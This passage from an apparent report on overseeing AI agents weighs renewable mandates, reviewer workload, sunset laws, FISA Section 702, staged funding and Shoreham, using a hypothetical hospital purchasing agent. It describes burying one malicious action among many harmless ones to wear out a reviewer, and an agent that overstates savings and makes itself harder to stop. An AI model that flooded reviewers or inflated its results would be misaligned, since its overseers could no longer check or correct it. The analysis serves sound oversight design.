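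These numbers don't transfer directly to the hospital, because a drone may need attention within minutes and a purchasing agent can usually wait for days. Still, operators in these studies handled more than five drones only when the automation could navigate without waiting for approval. Renewal requires approval by design, so it gives up some of that extra capacity.

Operators can also keep a large fleet moving by approving whatever it proposes. In one of the four-drone studies, operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually right and attacked more objects that were not targets. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a similar failure in the Iraq war, when crews of the US Patriot missile system had about 15 seconds to veto its decisions. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The crews also had poor training and confusing displays, so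 time pressure was only part of the cause.

### Thirty renewals a week

Some companies already have more than thirty agents. According to ITmedia's *社内9部門、62体のエージェントをどう運用？*, the Japanese AI training and consulting firm Uravation was running 62 in August 2026, with more than 250 automated jobs among them. People there design the work, approve it and judge its quality. Renewing all 62 mandates every week, at 45 minutes each, would take one person 46.5 hours a week.

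Individuals seem to manage far fewer when they work with the agents directly. *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?* (Clark, 2026) quotes Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive, who has heard that engineers should use ten agents at once but has learnt to run no more than two or three. ITPro's *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* reports a forecast by ServiceNow's chief executive that the average Fortune 500 firm will have 2.5 agents per employee within two years. His company sells software for controlling agents, so he has an interest in predicting a high number. At that ratio, a firm with 1,000 employees would have 2,500 agents, and if only 50 managers could renew mandates, each would be responsible for an average of 50 agents.

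Thirty weekly renewals would take up 60 per cent of the director's working week. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. She would reach that level after another 3.75 hours of any work, including running her department.

In a 45-minute review, the supervisor has time to read the agent's report, open the bank ledger, compare three products with the warehouse count and ring the head of stores. Cutting each review to 10 minutes would bring the total for thirty reviews down to 5 hours, but she would only have time to read the report. In the hospital case, the agent's own report shows a 10 per cent saving and nothing wrong.

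She could spend the same 5 hours on fewer, longer reviews. Suppose, using invented rates, that a full review catches a given fault 60 per cent of the time and a short one 10 per cent. With short weekly reviews, a fault would last about 66 days on average. She could fully review each agent only every four and a half weeks, but a fault would then last about 37 days on average. A short weekly review would have to catch a fault at least 17 per cent of the time to do as well. Frequent checks would still be better for faults that do serious harm within a week.

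### Attention as a budget

Turan makes a more general version of this argument. A reviewer has limited attention, so each harmless request they review leaves less for a dangerous one. Deciding what to send to a person is therefore partly a question of how to allocate that attention. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, likewise treats overseeing agents as allocating attention, whereas conventional software needed only commands.

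Turan changed the simulated reviewer's capacity, the number of requests handled before fatigue sets in, from 25 to 50 and to 10. Sending everything to the reviewer still protected less than sending only some things. With a capacity of 50, the best policy let 22 per cent of dangerous actions through, compared with 39 per cent when everything went to the reviewer. With a capacity of 10, the figures were 56 and 69 per cent.

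An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When a filter referred 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, an attack hidden behind 50 harmless actions had a 40 per cent chance of success. The attack did not succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions when the filter referred only 26 per cent. A large fleet could produce the same load by accident. If each of thirty agents asked the director two routine questions in one sitting, the simulated reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch only 30 per cent of dangerous requests by the sixtieth question.

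These results come only from modelling, not from a study of people. A reviewer who never tired would do best by reviewing everything. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, unlike real ones, so the true losses could be higher. Claude Code testers caught less as a session went on, but nobody has measured how many whole mandates a person can review before the quality drops.

### Ways to spend the hours

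The table gives rough weekly costs for the director's thirty agents, assuming that a full review takes 45 minutes.

| Method | Hours a week | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by stakes: ten agents weekly, twenty every four weeks | 11.25 | An agent with the wrong rank waits a month |
| Audit one agent chosen at random for four hours | 4 | Most agents wait months for an audit |
| Stagger the dates: six reviews a day | 22.5 | It saves no time |
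| Group similar agents in sixes: 45 minutes for the first, 15 for each of the others | 10 | A fault they all share doesn't stand out |
| Divide the agents among three people | 22.5 (7.5 each) | Nobody may see problems between agents |
| Have an AI reviewer read everything and refer six agents | 4.5 | No person sees a fault that it misses |

*Ways to review thirty agents, with invented settings.*

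Ranking agents by stakes is a sensible start, as long as the director considers everything an agent could do in total. The purchasing agent's average order is only about £1,800, so ranking by order size would put it near the bottom, even though it spends £36 million a year and wards depend on it.

Random audits make up for mistakes in the ranking because they reach agents that nobody is worried about. They also help estimate how often ordinary reviews miss serious faults. If 20 audits find 3 serious faults in agents that had just passed a review, the true rate is probably between 3 and 38 per cent, which is a rough but useful estimate. If one of the thirty agents is picked at random each week, any given agent has a 17 per cent chance of not being audited in a year. Auditing all thirty in random order before repeating any would prevent that, but the people running an agent would know after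 its audit that it wouldn't be audited again until the next round.

Staggered renewal dates prevent a queue and reduce the harm if the director is ill, since only six mandates a day can lapse. Agents that affect each other should still share a date. If one agent sells surplus equipment and another relies on that equipment as a backup, a director who reviews them a fortnight apart might find nothing wrong with either.

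Grouping works best for agents doing the same job in different places. If six agents buy for six hospitals and one cuts its saline orders by a quarter, the difference is easy to see. But if all six share a mandate that omits the reserve stock, they will all cut their orders and none will stand out. The benefit of grouping also depends on the agents being alike. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues note that almost every study they compared used identical vehicles, and they suspect that the variety of vehicles may limit operators more than the number does.

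Several human reviewers can share the work, but they may apply different standards. Turan had an AI model label 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Real colleagues might disagree less, and the hospital group could check this by occasionally giving two of them the same report.

An AI reviewer can read every report in full, but like an AI that writes summaries, it may share the agents' errors. Withholding the agents' own account of the work from the reviewer seems to help. In *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), a developer of software for running many agents says that code reviewers that never saw the original discussion regularly spot an option the first agent missed. This is one practitioner's impression, with no figures to support it. An AI check can also be too narrow. Uravation uses one agent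 to confirm that about 140 automated jobs are running properly, which is useful but doesn't show whether anyone still wants those jobs done. The director should therefore randomly audit some of the agents that the AI reviewer has cleared.

### A limit on agents per person

The simplest answer is to cap how many agents one person may be responsible for. Anyone can check a cap by counting, while every other method relies on a judgement that may be wrong, such as which agents matter most or whether an AI reviewer makes different mistakes.

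A cap also prevents reviews from becoming less thorough without anyone deciding that they should. A director with 5 hours a week for renewals can give six agents 50 minutes each. Each new agent looks like a small addition, but by the thirtieth she has 10 minutes for each and no longer opens the bank ledger. With a cap, someone who wants another agent has to find another principal for it, retire an existing agent or argue openly for a higher limit. The director would find it hard to notice the decline herself. In the drone experiment, most of the waiting occurred because operators didn't realise that anything needed their attention.

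Capping the director at ten agents could be expensive. If the director can spare 8 hours a week, ten agents take up 7.5 of them, and the other twenty need new principals. If each of those twenty is worth £1,000 a week to the hospital group, giving them up would cost £1.04 million a year. Paying other people to review them, at the earlier figure of £200 a review, would cost £208,000 a year. With enough reviewers, the group would lose only the agents that are worth less than their reviews cost, which it probably should not be running anyway.

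But there may not be enough reviewers, because the work needs people who understand the wards and have the authority to refuse, and a hospital can't hire many of them quickly. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The software engineer Viktor Farcic estimates in DevOps Paradox's *Zero-Human Companies Still Need Humans* (2026) that he can review about five pieces of work a night, so a business producing a hundred a day would need nineteen more reviewers. A competitor that skipped the reviews would save their wages and might not suffer for it until something went wrong.

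People can also get around a cap by combining agents. Nine of Uravation's 62 agents are managers that coordinate the other 53, so a cap that applied only to managers would miss most of the agents. Combining thirty mandates into one doesn't reduce what the director has to check. The drone studies give no single number that suits every job, so it would be better to set the limit in hours of full review, timed on real renewals. With 8 hours, the director could review six high-stakes agents every week and eight others every four weeks. That would take 6 hours and leave 2 for event-triggered reviews, but she would have fourteen agents instead of thirty.

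## Authority that ends unless renewed: the Texas sunset law

Even a director with only fourteen mandates will sometimes reach a renewal date without having decided whether to renew. Texas has planned for this since 1977, when its legislature passed a sunset law. Under such a law, a public body closes on a set date unless lawmakers vote to keep it. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 bodies due for review over the next 12 years. Lawmakers usually continue a body for another 12 years, the longest term the law allows.

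### How Texas reviews an agency

The *Texas Sunset Act* requires an agency to begin the process about two years before its closing date by sending the Sunset commission a report on itself. The commission must then verify the report. Commission staff can attend the agency's closed meetings and read its files, including confidential legal advice. According to the Texas Comptroller, they also use interviews, field visits, focus groups and surveys. A staff review typically takes three to eight months, according to the Oregon Legislature.

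Anyone can send the staff comments in confidence until the staff publish their findings. The commission, which has ten legislators and two members of the public, then holds a hearing where the agency responds. It votes on its recommendations at a second meeting. Those recommendations go into a bill, which lawmakers can change or reject and the governor can veto. If no bill becomes law, the agency closes.

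Sunset reviewers first ask whether the state still needs an agency, while other Texas watchdogs check whether it has spent its money properly and obeyed the law. The hospital's purchasing agent would pass a check of its spending and limits, but reviewers following the Texas model might catch its mistake. They would visit the store room, and the head of stores could tell them about the shrinking reserve without the purchasing team finding out.

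After its closing date, an agency has until 1 September of the following year to finish its business, and it normally keeps all its powers during that time. Its contracts and debts remain valid, and the governor names another agency to honour them. The hospital group also needs someone to take over its agent's contracts, but it shouldn't let the agent keep full powers for another year, because the agent could place 22,000 more orders in that time.

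### What 603 reviews led to

The Sunset Advisory Commission counts 603 agencies and programmes reviewed since 1977. Texas abolished 42 of them and merged 54 into others. The remaining 507, or 84 per cent, presumably continued, but the commission gives no separate figure for continuations, and the 603 may include some agencies more than once.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether anyone looked carefully, as with the permission prompts in Claude Code. But Texas often changes the agencies it continues. Lawmakers have passed 80 per cent of the commission's recommended changes to the law since 2001. The 2018–19 review of the state's alcohol regulator, for example, found laws that had hardly changed since 1935, and cut the number of licence and permit types from 75 to 36. This is a good result, but the sunset law was by then four decades old, so earlier reviews presumably left most of those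 rules alone.

The commission estimates that its reviews have returned $17 for every dollar spent on them since 1985. It expects the 2025 changes to save about $135 million over five years. One recommendation, on prison rehabilitation programmes, is expected to save more than that total, but others will cost money. These are the commission's estimates of its own work, and nobody knows which changes lawmakers would have made without a closing date to force a vote.

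Colorado passed the first sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. Around a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, often because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few agencies. This doesn't prove that sunset laws fail, since a review can be worthwhile without closing anything. Comparing these states with the ones that kept their laws wouldn't isolate the law's effect either, because the states that kept them may have had better legislative staff to begin with. But a hospital group that sets renewal dates without giving anyone time for the reviews should expect similar complaints.

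### One lapse by accident and one by choice

In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without continuing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, wanted lawmakers to limit property taxes and to restrict which public bathrooms transgender people could use. He could force a special session on those subjects by holding up a bill the state had to pass. The governor called the session, and lawmakers extended the board for two years. The dispute had little to do with how well the board did its job.

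The Texas Lottery Commission closed in a more orderly way in 2025. Its sunset review found that it had been passive in important parts of its work, and lawmakers declined to pass either of the two bills that would have continued it. They passed a separate law moving the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department. The lottery will now end on 1 September 2029 unless they renew it, after four years instead of the usual twelve. Lawmakers could let the commission lapse because another department was ready to do its work.

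### Section 702 and the missed deadline of 2026

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and the FBI can search for these messages without a warrant. Congress passed the section in 2008 with an automatic repeal date, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On* describes how a later renewal nearly failed. The Senate passed a two-year extension in April 2024, shortly after the midnight deadline.

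The next renewal did fail.

| Date in 2026 | What Congress did | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | House Republicans blocked renewals of five years and 18 months, and Congress passed a 10-day extension | 30 April |
| 29 April | The House passed a three-year renewal, 235 to 191 | None, because the Senate didn't take it up |
| 30 April | Congress passed a six-week extension | 12 June |
| 11 June | The House rejected another short extension, 198 to 218 | None, and the section lapsed on 12 June |

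*Attempts to renew Section 702, from CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*, Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026), Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* and IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.*

Some members of Congress held out for a warrant requirement, which concerned how agencies use the section, while others wanted concessions on unrelated matters. ABC News (2026) reported that House leaders combined the three-year renewal with a ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency to satisfy Republican hardliners. In June, Democrats refused to back an extension while Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence background, was acting head of national intelligence. President Trump later made his support conditional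 on his elections bill.

Collection continued after the section lapsed because a special court also approves the programme for up to a year at a time, and its latest approval runs until 17 March 2027. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* had pointed this out before the lapse, arguing that talk of the programme "going dark" was a way to pressure lawmakers into a bill without reforms. Supporters of the section had warned of disaster, and Fox News' *FISA showdown* quotes one of them, the senior Democrat Jim Himes, as saying that history might judge a lapse to be among the worst intelligence failures of the time. In Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley accepts that the court's approval is a safeguard but warns that lawsuits could still interrupt collection. By November the new intelligence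 director, Jay Clayton, was telling Congress that collection had not fallen substantially, but he still wanted a prompt renewal in case companies began to refuse orders.

Congress also lacked an independent record it needed for the decision. IBTimes UK reports that the court, in its March ruling, objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary, but had published neither by late October. Meanwhile, an official fact sheet listed the FBI's compliance rate as 98.9 per cent.

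Earlier renewals gave Congress a chance to set conditions. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that the 2024 renewal codified the FBI's internal procedures for approving searches about Americans. The FBI's count of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The renewal can't explain the whole drop, because the FBI already had the procedures, and the count may leave out searches made through the disputed filters.

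The section was still lapsed in early December 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes an effort by senior Democrats to restore it before newly elected members arrive. Supporters hoped to attach it to the yearly defence bill, which would deny opponents a separate vote on a warrant requirement.

### Preparing for a lapse

The court's approval prevented a sudden stop, but it also meant the lapse changed very little. A fallback for an AI agent should be narrower than the mandate it replaces and have its own end date, because otherwise the director can miss a renewal and barely notice.

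Whether lapse is the right default also depends on the fallback. Suppose the director misses a renewal date, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the mandate has a fault she would have caught. If the fault does £1,000 of harm a day and the agent continues for another 90 days, the expected harm is £9,000. Lapse is the better default only if a halt costs less than that. A human buyer might cover a fortnight for £3,000, but a halt that left wards without saline would cost far more than £9,000.

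The hospital agent's mistake makes halting it more dangerous. On 1 January the reserve stock would have lasted 30 days, more than enough to supply the wards through a fortnight without deliveries. By 31 March it would last only six days. An agent can therefore unintentionally become harder to stop by using up what the hospital would rely on during a halt. Long contracts can have a similar effect by raising the cost of leaving.

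The group's planned fallback, reusing a fortnight of last month's routine orders, is also flawed because those orders already leave out replacements for expired stock. The group should instead copy orders from before the agent took over, and have a buyer try placing them once before anyone depends on the fallback.

Short extensions need limits. The two extensions of Section 702 in spring 2026 added 53 days, during which agencies kept all their powers. The hospital's reserve has been shrinking by about eight days' worth a month, so if the director extended the agent's full mandate by a fortnight on 31 March, the reserve would fall from six days to about two. Six of these extensions in a row would let the agent run for almost a quarter without a review. She could instead allow one extension per term, for routine orders only and for at most a fortnight, and have someone more senior approve any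 further one.

She should also decide some time before the term ends. The Texas legislature's regular session finishes around the end of May, and agencies it hasn't renewed close on 1 September. In 2017, that gap left time for a special session. On a 90-day mandate, deciding ten days before the end would let a buyer prepare to take over.

If the agent is cheap to stop, the people who must sign its renewal also have less bargaining power. If stopping it would cost the group £500,000, anyone who must sign could demand almost that much in return. A finance director might refuse to sign until the purchasing department accepted an unrelated budget cut. If stopping it costs £3,000, the purchasing director can let the mandate lapse while they argue. The group can also require each renewal to deal with one mandate and nothing else, which Congress did not do.

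### When stopping is dangerous

One objection to lapse by default is that an official's forgetfulness can harm the public, because some work can't stop even for an hour. Suppose the hospital group also has an agent that dispatches ambulances at night. If its authority lapsed at midnight because a manager had forgotten to renew it, people could die before anyone took over. Grassley made the same objection about intelligence, where he said minutes matter.

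The Texas Sunset commission also reviews the state's river authorities, but the law forbids abolishing them in that process. These reviews can still produce instructions, as in 2025, when the commission told four river authorities to improve their planning and purchasing. But without a closing date, lawmakers have less reason to act on what a review finds. The State Department is an extreme example of weak enforcement, with more than half of its computer systems running without a current approval.

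If nobody renews the agent's authority on time, that authority could shrink instead of ending. The ambulance agent would go on dispatching under its existing rules, but it could not change those rules, accept a new model or cover another district. The overdue decision would pass to the duty manager at once and to the chief executive after 24 hours. This protects callers from a sudden halt, and the quick escalation makes the agent unlikely to run for months unreviewed.

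Reducing the agent's powers would not help if the fault lay in the dispatching itself, because an agent that ranked chest pain too low would continue to do so. The group would then need people who could take over within minutes, and it can only know whether they can by having them practise. Human dispatchers could run the service for an hour each month, at a quiet time and with the agent standing by. If they can't manage that hour, the group has no safe way to withdraw the agent's authority, even if its mandate has an end date.

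## Staged funding and costly exits: venture capital and the Shoreham nuclear plant

Practice can show whether people are able to take over from an agent, but taking over may still cost more than letting the agent continue. Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies that often fail, keep down the cost of abandoning a company by releasing their money in stages.

### Money in rounds

A venture capital firm usually funds a company in stages, called rounds. It pays for a period of work, looks at the results and decides whether to pay for more. If it declines and no other investor steps in, the company may have to close. A round is therefore much like a mandate that lapses unless someone renews it.

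Staging can make a losing investment worthwhile. Suppose a company needs £5 million and has a one in five chance of success. It would be worth £20 million to the investor if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. An investor who pays the whole £5 million at the start loses £1 million on average. If the investor first pays £1 million for work that reveals whether the company will succeed, and pays the other £4 million only if it will, the investor gains £2.2 million on average.

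The gain depends on the investor refusing to pay again when the news is bad. If half of the failing companies also get the second payment, the average gain falls to £0.6 million. If more than about 69 per cent of them get it, the investor loses money.

Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, examined a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors checked on companies more often in industries where companies had few tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, spent heavily on research, or had market values well above the value in their accounts, which usually means that much of the value lies in future growth. In such industries, outsiders have more difficulty judging what the founders are doing, and there is less to sell if the company fails. Gompers adds that investors kept the option to stop funding projects with little chance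 of going public.

Distance has a similar effect. Tian (2011), in *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing*, found that investors farther from a company funded it in more rounds, closer together and with less money in each. Investors who can't easily visit a company presumably rely more on formal reviews.

By the same reasoning, the hospital's director could give a longer term to an agent that buys ordinary gloves than to an agent that commissions a custom ordering system, because the group can use or resell the gloves whatever happens. She should also choose shorter terms if her office is two hours from the warehouse.

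### Gates that rarely close

Companies that develop new products often stage their own projects in this way. Many use Stage-Gate, a method that Robert Cooper developed in the 1980s. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, from the product developers' association PDMA, lists continuing or killing projects without clear criteria among the typical problems of the 1980s. According to the company Stage-Gate, which promotes the method, a project must pass a gate before each new stage of work. At the gate, senior managers decide whether to continue the project and what resources to give it. They judge it against criteria set beforehand, such as a test result or a minimum expected profit. They can let the project go ahead, kill it, hold it until conditions improve, or send it back for rework.

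For example, the hospital's director might put all new contracts on hold for three weeks while staff finish a stock count. A hold needs its own end date, as does the fallback after a lapse.

The evidence that gates seldom kill projects is mostly indirect. The University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 4*, a digest of research on product development, draws on a survey of 105 business units. It lists gates "where projects really do get killed" as a best practice, which suggests that such gates are not the norm. Cooper himself has called for "gates with teeth". Neither remark provides a measured kill rate, and a low rate could also mean that a firm had chosen its projects well.

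### Results dressed up for the next round

Founders know which results will decide the next round of funding. In Cornelli and Yosha's model (*Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, 2003), an investor can abandon a project between stages, so the founder has a reason to make short-term results look better than they are to reduce the chance of closure. For example, a founder might persuade customers to place their January orders in December.

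Cornelli and Yosha propose discouraging founders from exaggerating results by using a convertible security, such as a loan that the investor can exchange for a large part of the company's shares. Impressive results make the investor more likely to exchange it, so a founder who exaggerates risks losing much of the company. In their model, a well-designed security removes the temptation to exaggerate, but this is weaker evidence than a test on real companies.

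The hospital's agent unintentionally overstated its results, since nearly two-fifths of its first-quarter saving came from running down stock. The agent owns no shares it could lose, but a similar arrangement could influence the company that sells it. Suppose the seller charges 10 per cent of savings. The reported saving of £1 million would earn it £100,000, while the £605,000 that remains after replacing the stock would earn £60,500. If the group pays only after the warehouse count, the seller gains nothing from run-down stock and has a reason to build an agent that accounts for it.

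Investors can also fix the conditions for later payments at the start, negotiate each round afresh, or mix the two. *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) studied German contracts covering 464 rounds of investment in 290 companies and found all three. The choice depended partly on how much bargaining power each side expected to have when the company next needed money. Fixed conditions tell a founder in advance which results to make look good, but open negotiation favours whichever side has become harder to replace. By autumn the hospital group may depend heavily on the agent's seller, so the director should agree the price of later terms in January. She can still keep the right to look at anything she likes before renewing.

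### A mandate that grows

The hospital group could copy the investors by giving the agent a few powers at first and adding more as evidence comes in. The table shows one way to divide the first six months.

| Round | Term | What the agent may do | What the director needs before the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | Propose orders for one hospital, which a human buyer places | The buyer's list of proposals that needed changing |
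| 2 | 60 days | Place that hospital's orders up to £5,000 each, with no long contracts | A warehouse count showing at least 25 days of reserve stock |
| 3 | 90 days | Place orders up to £50,000 for the whole group, with contracts of up to three months | Savings after replacing used stock, and an estimate of the exit cost |

*A staged mandate for the hospital's purchasing agent, with invented limits.*

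Suppose the first hospital uses a tenth of the group's supplies, and the agent forgets the reserve stock there as before. If the buyer follows its proposals, a stock count after 90 days will show about 6 days of stock. Rebuilding the reserve would cost around £39,500 instead of £395,000, and one hospital would be at risk instead of ten. The director would still have to ask for the stock count, because a test of savings alone would again reward the agent for running down the reserve.

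While staging limits the agent to one hospital, the group gives up nine-tenths of the £605,000 it could have saved that quarter, or about £545,000. The cost of replacing stock alone hardly justifies that loss. Staging makes more sense as protection against a winter in which every hospital runs short at once, and the group could reduce the loss by shortening the first two rounds.

Short rounds can also end good projects too early. The economist Parry notes that this is a common result in models of venture capital, and his own model suggests that funding is biased against projects that take a long time to pay off. When he moves 5 per cent of venture funding from early to late rounds in a simulation of the UK, without raising the total, stock-market listings rise by 15 per cent. An agent that spends its first two months testing suppliers may save nothing in that time, while one that stops replacing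 expired saline saves money at once.

### Shoreham

Staging protects an investor only while the investor can still afford to stop. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) could in principle have cancelled its nuclear plant at Shoreham, east of New York City, at any point during construction. According to *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993), the plant's estimated cost rose from $75 million when LILCO announced the project in 1966 to more than $5 billion over the next 23 years. LILCO then abandoned the plant under an agreement with New York State, before commercial operation had begun.

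The estimates in the table come mainly from the New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996). The 1976 estimate comes from the magazine *Rain* (1977), which noted that LILCO raised the cost and pushed back the completion date almost every year.

| Date | Cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $65–75 million | Not given |
| 1967 | $124 million | 1973 |
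| 1969 | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1973 | $560 million | 1977 |
| 1976 | $969 million | 1979 |
| Final | $5.6 billion | Never opened commercially |

*LILCO's estimates for Shoreham and the final cost it claimed. Accounts differ on some of the early figures.*

US consumer prices roughly tripled between the mid-1960s and mid-1980s, and LILCO enlarged the planned reactor from 540 to 820 megawatts. Inflation and the larger reactor together explain only a small part of the 75-fold increase in the plant's cost.

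The reasons for continuing changed over time. In the late 1960s LILCO expected demand for electricity to grow and thought a larger reactor would be more economical. The Appellate Division of the New York Supreme Court recounts in *Long Island Lighting Co. v. Public Service Com'n of State of N.Y* (1987) that in 1968 the company's vice-president of engineering advised it to defer the project because the regulatory and economic outlook was poor. The board authorized the larger reactor instead. LILCO didn't enlarge the containment area around it, so workers later got in one another's way.

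One early control also failed. LILCO's policy required the board to approve large contracts in advance, but LILCO gave its main engineering firm, Stone and Webster, a cost-plus contract without that approval. A cost-plus contract pays a firm its costs plus a fee, so the customer bears any overrun.

LILCO blamed most of the delay and extra cost on increasingly strict federal rules, but in December 1985 the state's Public Service Commission concluded that the company had also made serious management errors. In August 1971 the company halted engineering work at 55 per cent complete, although it had planned to reach 80 per cent without interruption. When planning resumed 13 months later, Stone and Webster assigned less experienced engineers, and LILCO lost its priority with suppliers. According to the Appellate Division, LILCO had not studied whether a shutdown was wise, and the case shows that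 a hold can be costly if nobody has planned how to restart.

By 1983 LILCO had completed major construction and still needed permission to run the plant. That year the back-up diesel generators failed a test, and Suffolk County withdrew from planning an evacuation. LILCO kept going and borrowed more with each delay. The New York State Comptroller puts the cost of debt at $2 billion, nearly 36 per cent of the total.

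In August 1985 LILCO ran the reactor at low power, which contaminated the plant with radioactivity. Company officials later said they had thought a full licence was probable and that waiting would only add to the cost. Federal regulators did grant the full licence in April 1989, but in the same month the state commission approved a settlement in which LILCO promised never to operate the plant.

Decommissioning cost $181.5 million, part of about $965 million in closure and property costs. A reactor that had never run would have needed no radioactive clean-up, so the test made closing the plant more expensive just when its future was least certain.

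The people who made these decisions paid little of the cost themselves. The commission made shareholders absorb $1.4 billion because of management's errors and left customers to pay $4.2 billion over 40 years. In 1994 Shoreham accounted for 32 per cent of an average customer's bill. A company that expects to recover the cost of a finished plant from its customers has less reason to abandon the project.

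### Sunk costs and real traps

Money already spent on a project can change whether it is worth finishing, because less remains to be paid. Continuing with Shoreham was therefore not necessarily a sunk-cost error, which means continuing because of money that is gone whatever happens next. Someone makes this error if they go on the less enjoyable of two holidays because they paid more for it.

Suppose a project costs £10 million and will be worth £6 million when finished, but nothing before then. No company should start it. But a company that has already spent £7 million does better to finish, because another £3 million buys something worth £6 million.

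| Already spent | Cost to finish | Gain from finishing, counted from today |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £10m | −£4m |
| £2m | £8m | −£2m |
| £4m | £6m | £0 |
| £7m | £3m | £3m |
| £9m | £1m | £5m |

*A project that costs £10 million and is worth £6 million when finished.*

The company loses £4 million in total if it finishes, and £7 million if it stops after spending £7 million. A manager who ignores sunk costs, as textbooks advise, will correctly choose to finish. A review can correct the earlier mistake only before spending reaches £4 million. If the company spends £1 million a month, a yearly review comes too late, and only the first quarterly review, at the end of the third month, comes in time.

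An exit cost brings that point forward. If stopping would also cost £1 million, finishing becomes the better choice once the company has spent £3 million. If the company could instead sell the unfinished work for £2 million, stopping would remain the better choice until it had spent £6 million. Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, likewise suggest that costs that arise only if a project stops may be crucial to the decision to continue.

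Experiments don't always separate the sunk-cost error from the trap. Garland and Conlon (1998) note that many earlier studies varied the money spent and the nearness to completion together, so people who wanted to continue a project that had used most of its budget may have been thinking about how little work was left. Gwern argues in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* that apparent sunk-cost errors by individuals often aren't errors. He finds the cases in organizations more convincing, but thinks they probably have causes outside psychology, such as competition. Managers may also stay committed because they are personally responsible for the original choice, but a newcomer with no stake in that choice could still face the same trap.

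The case for finishing a project depends on the estimated cost of the remaining work, and LILCO's estimates were badly wrong. In 1973, when construction was just beginning, the company expected to spend a tenth of what Shoreham finally cost. It would almost certainly have stopped if it had known the true figure, so a bad forecast explains its decision to continue better than sunk costs do. Sunk costs are a more plausible explanation by 1983, when most of the building work was complete, though finishing could have been sensible if LILCO had been able to open the plant.

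A reviewer can protect against this by comparing earlier estimates with actual costs. If past estimates of the remaining cost were typically half the true figure, finishing the project in the table will probably cost nearer £6 million than the estimated £3 million, and there is nothing to gain by finishing. Without that correction, a project can appear to need only another £3 million each year it is reviewed.

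Shoreham shows that repeated opportunities to reconsider a project can go unused, but not how often this happens, since it is a single case that researchers chose because it went so badly. Part of its cost also came from poorly managed construction, which could have happened on a project worth finishing.

### Why lenders refinance bad projects

A lender can fall into the trap while acting sensibly at every step. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) explain how this happens in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, using a model of a bank that can't tell good projects from poor ones when it first lends.

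Suppose each project needs £1 million a period. A good project finishes after one period and makes a profit. A poor one takes two periods and pays nothing until the end, when it returns £1.5 million after deducting the cost of the bank's supervision. A bank that knew from the start that a project was poor would not lend £2 million to get £1.5 million back. But if the bank finds out after one period, it has already spent the first million. Lending a second reduces its loss from £1 million to £0.5 million, so it refinances the project.

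The bank would like to threaten to close any slow project, but the threat isn't believable because both sides would do better by renegotiating once a project turned out to be slow. An entrepreneur with a poor project therefore expects to finish it, and may apply for the loan because completing it gives her experience, reputation or perks. She wouldn't apply if she expected closure, since in the model a project that stops halfway leaves her worse off than never starting.

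Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to divide the loan between banks. If the first bank has only £1 million, the entrepreneur needs a second bank for the rest. The second bank can't see how carefully the first has supervised the project, and it takes part of the final return. The first bank therefore gains less from supervising and does less of it, which makes the project less valuable. If the return falls from £1.5 million to £0.9 million, nobody will lend the second million. Entrepreneurs with poor projects know this, so they don't apply for funding.

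More generally, let Π\* be a poor project's return with one lender and Π\*\* its return with two, both measured in units of the second loan. Dividing the money keeps poor projects out when

Π\* > 1 > Π\*\*

If both returns are above 1, the banks will refinance the project either way. If both are below 1, even a single bank will refuse.

The model offers an economic explanation for what János Kornai called the soft budget constraint, in which state-owned firms in socialist economies ran up losses because they expected the state to cover them. A state that can always print more money cannot credibly refuse to cover them. A lender that cares about everyone's welfare refinances even more readily, because it counts the entrepreneur's benefit as well as its own return. A public hospital group might have the same weakness if it worried about the staff whose jobs depended on a failing project.

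Dividing the money also discourages slow projects that would have been very profitable. In a later version of the model, an economy can settle into small lenders and quick projects, even though people would be better off with large lenders and longer projects. Dewatripont and Maskin thought this might help explain why British and American companies seemed more focused on the short term than German and Japanese ones.

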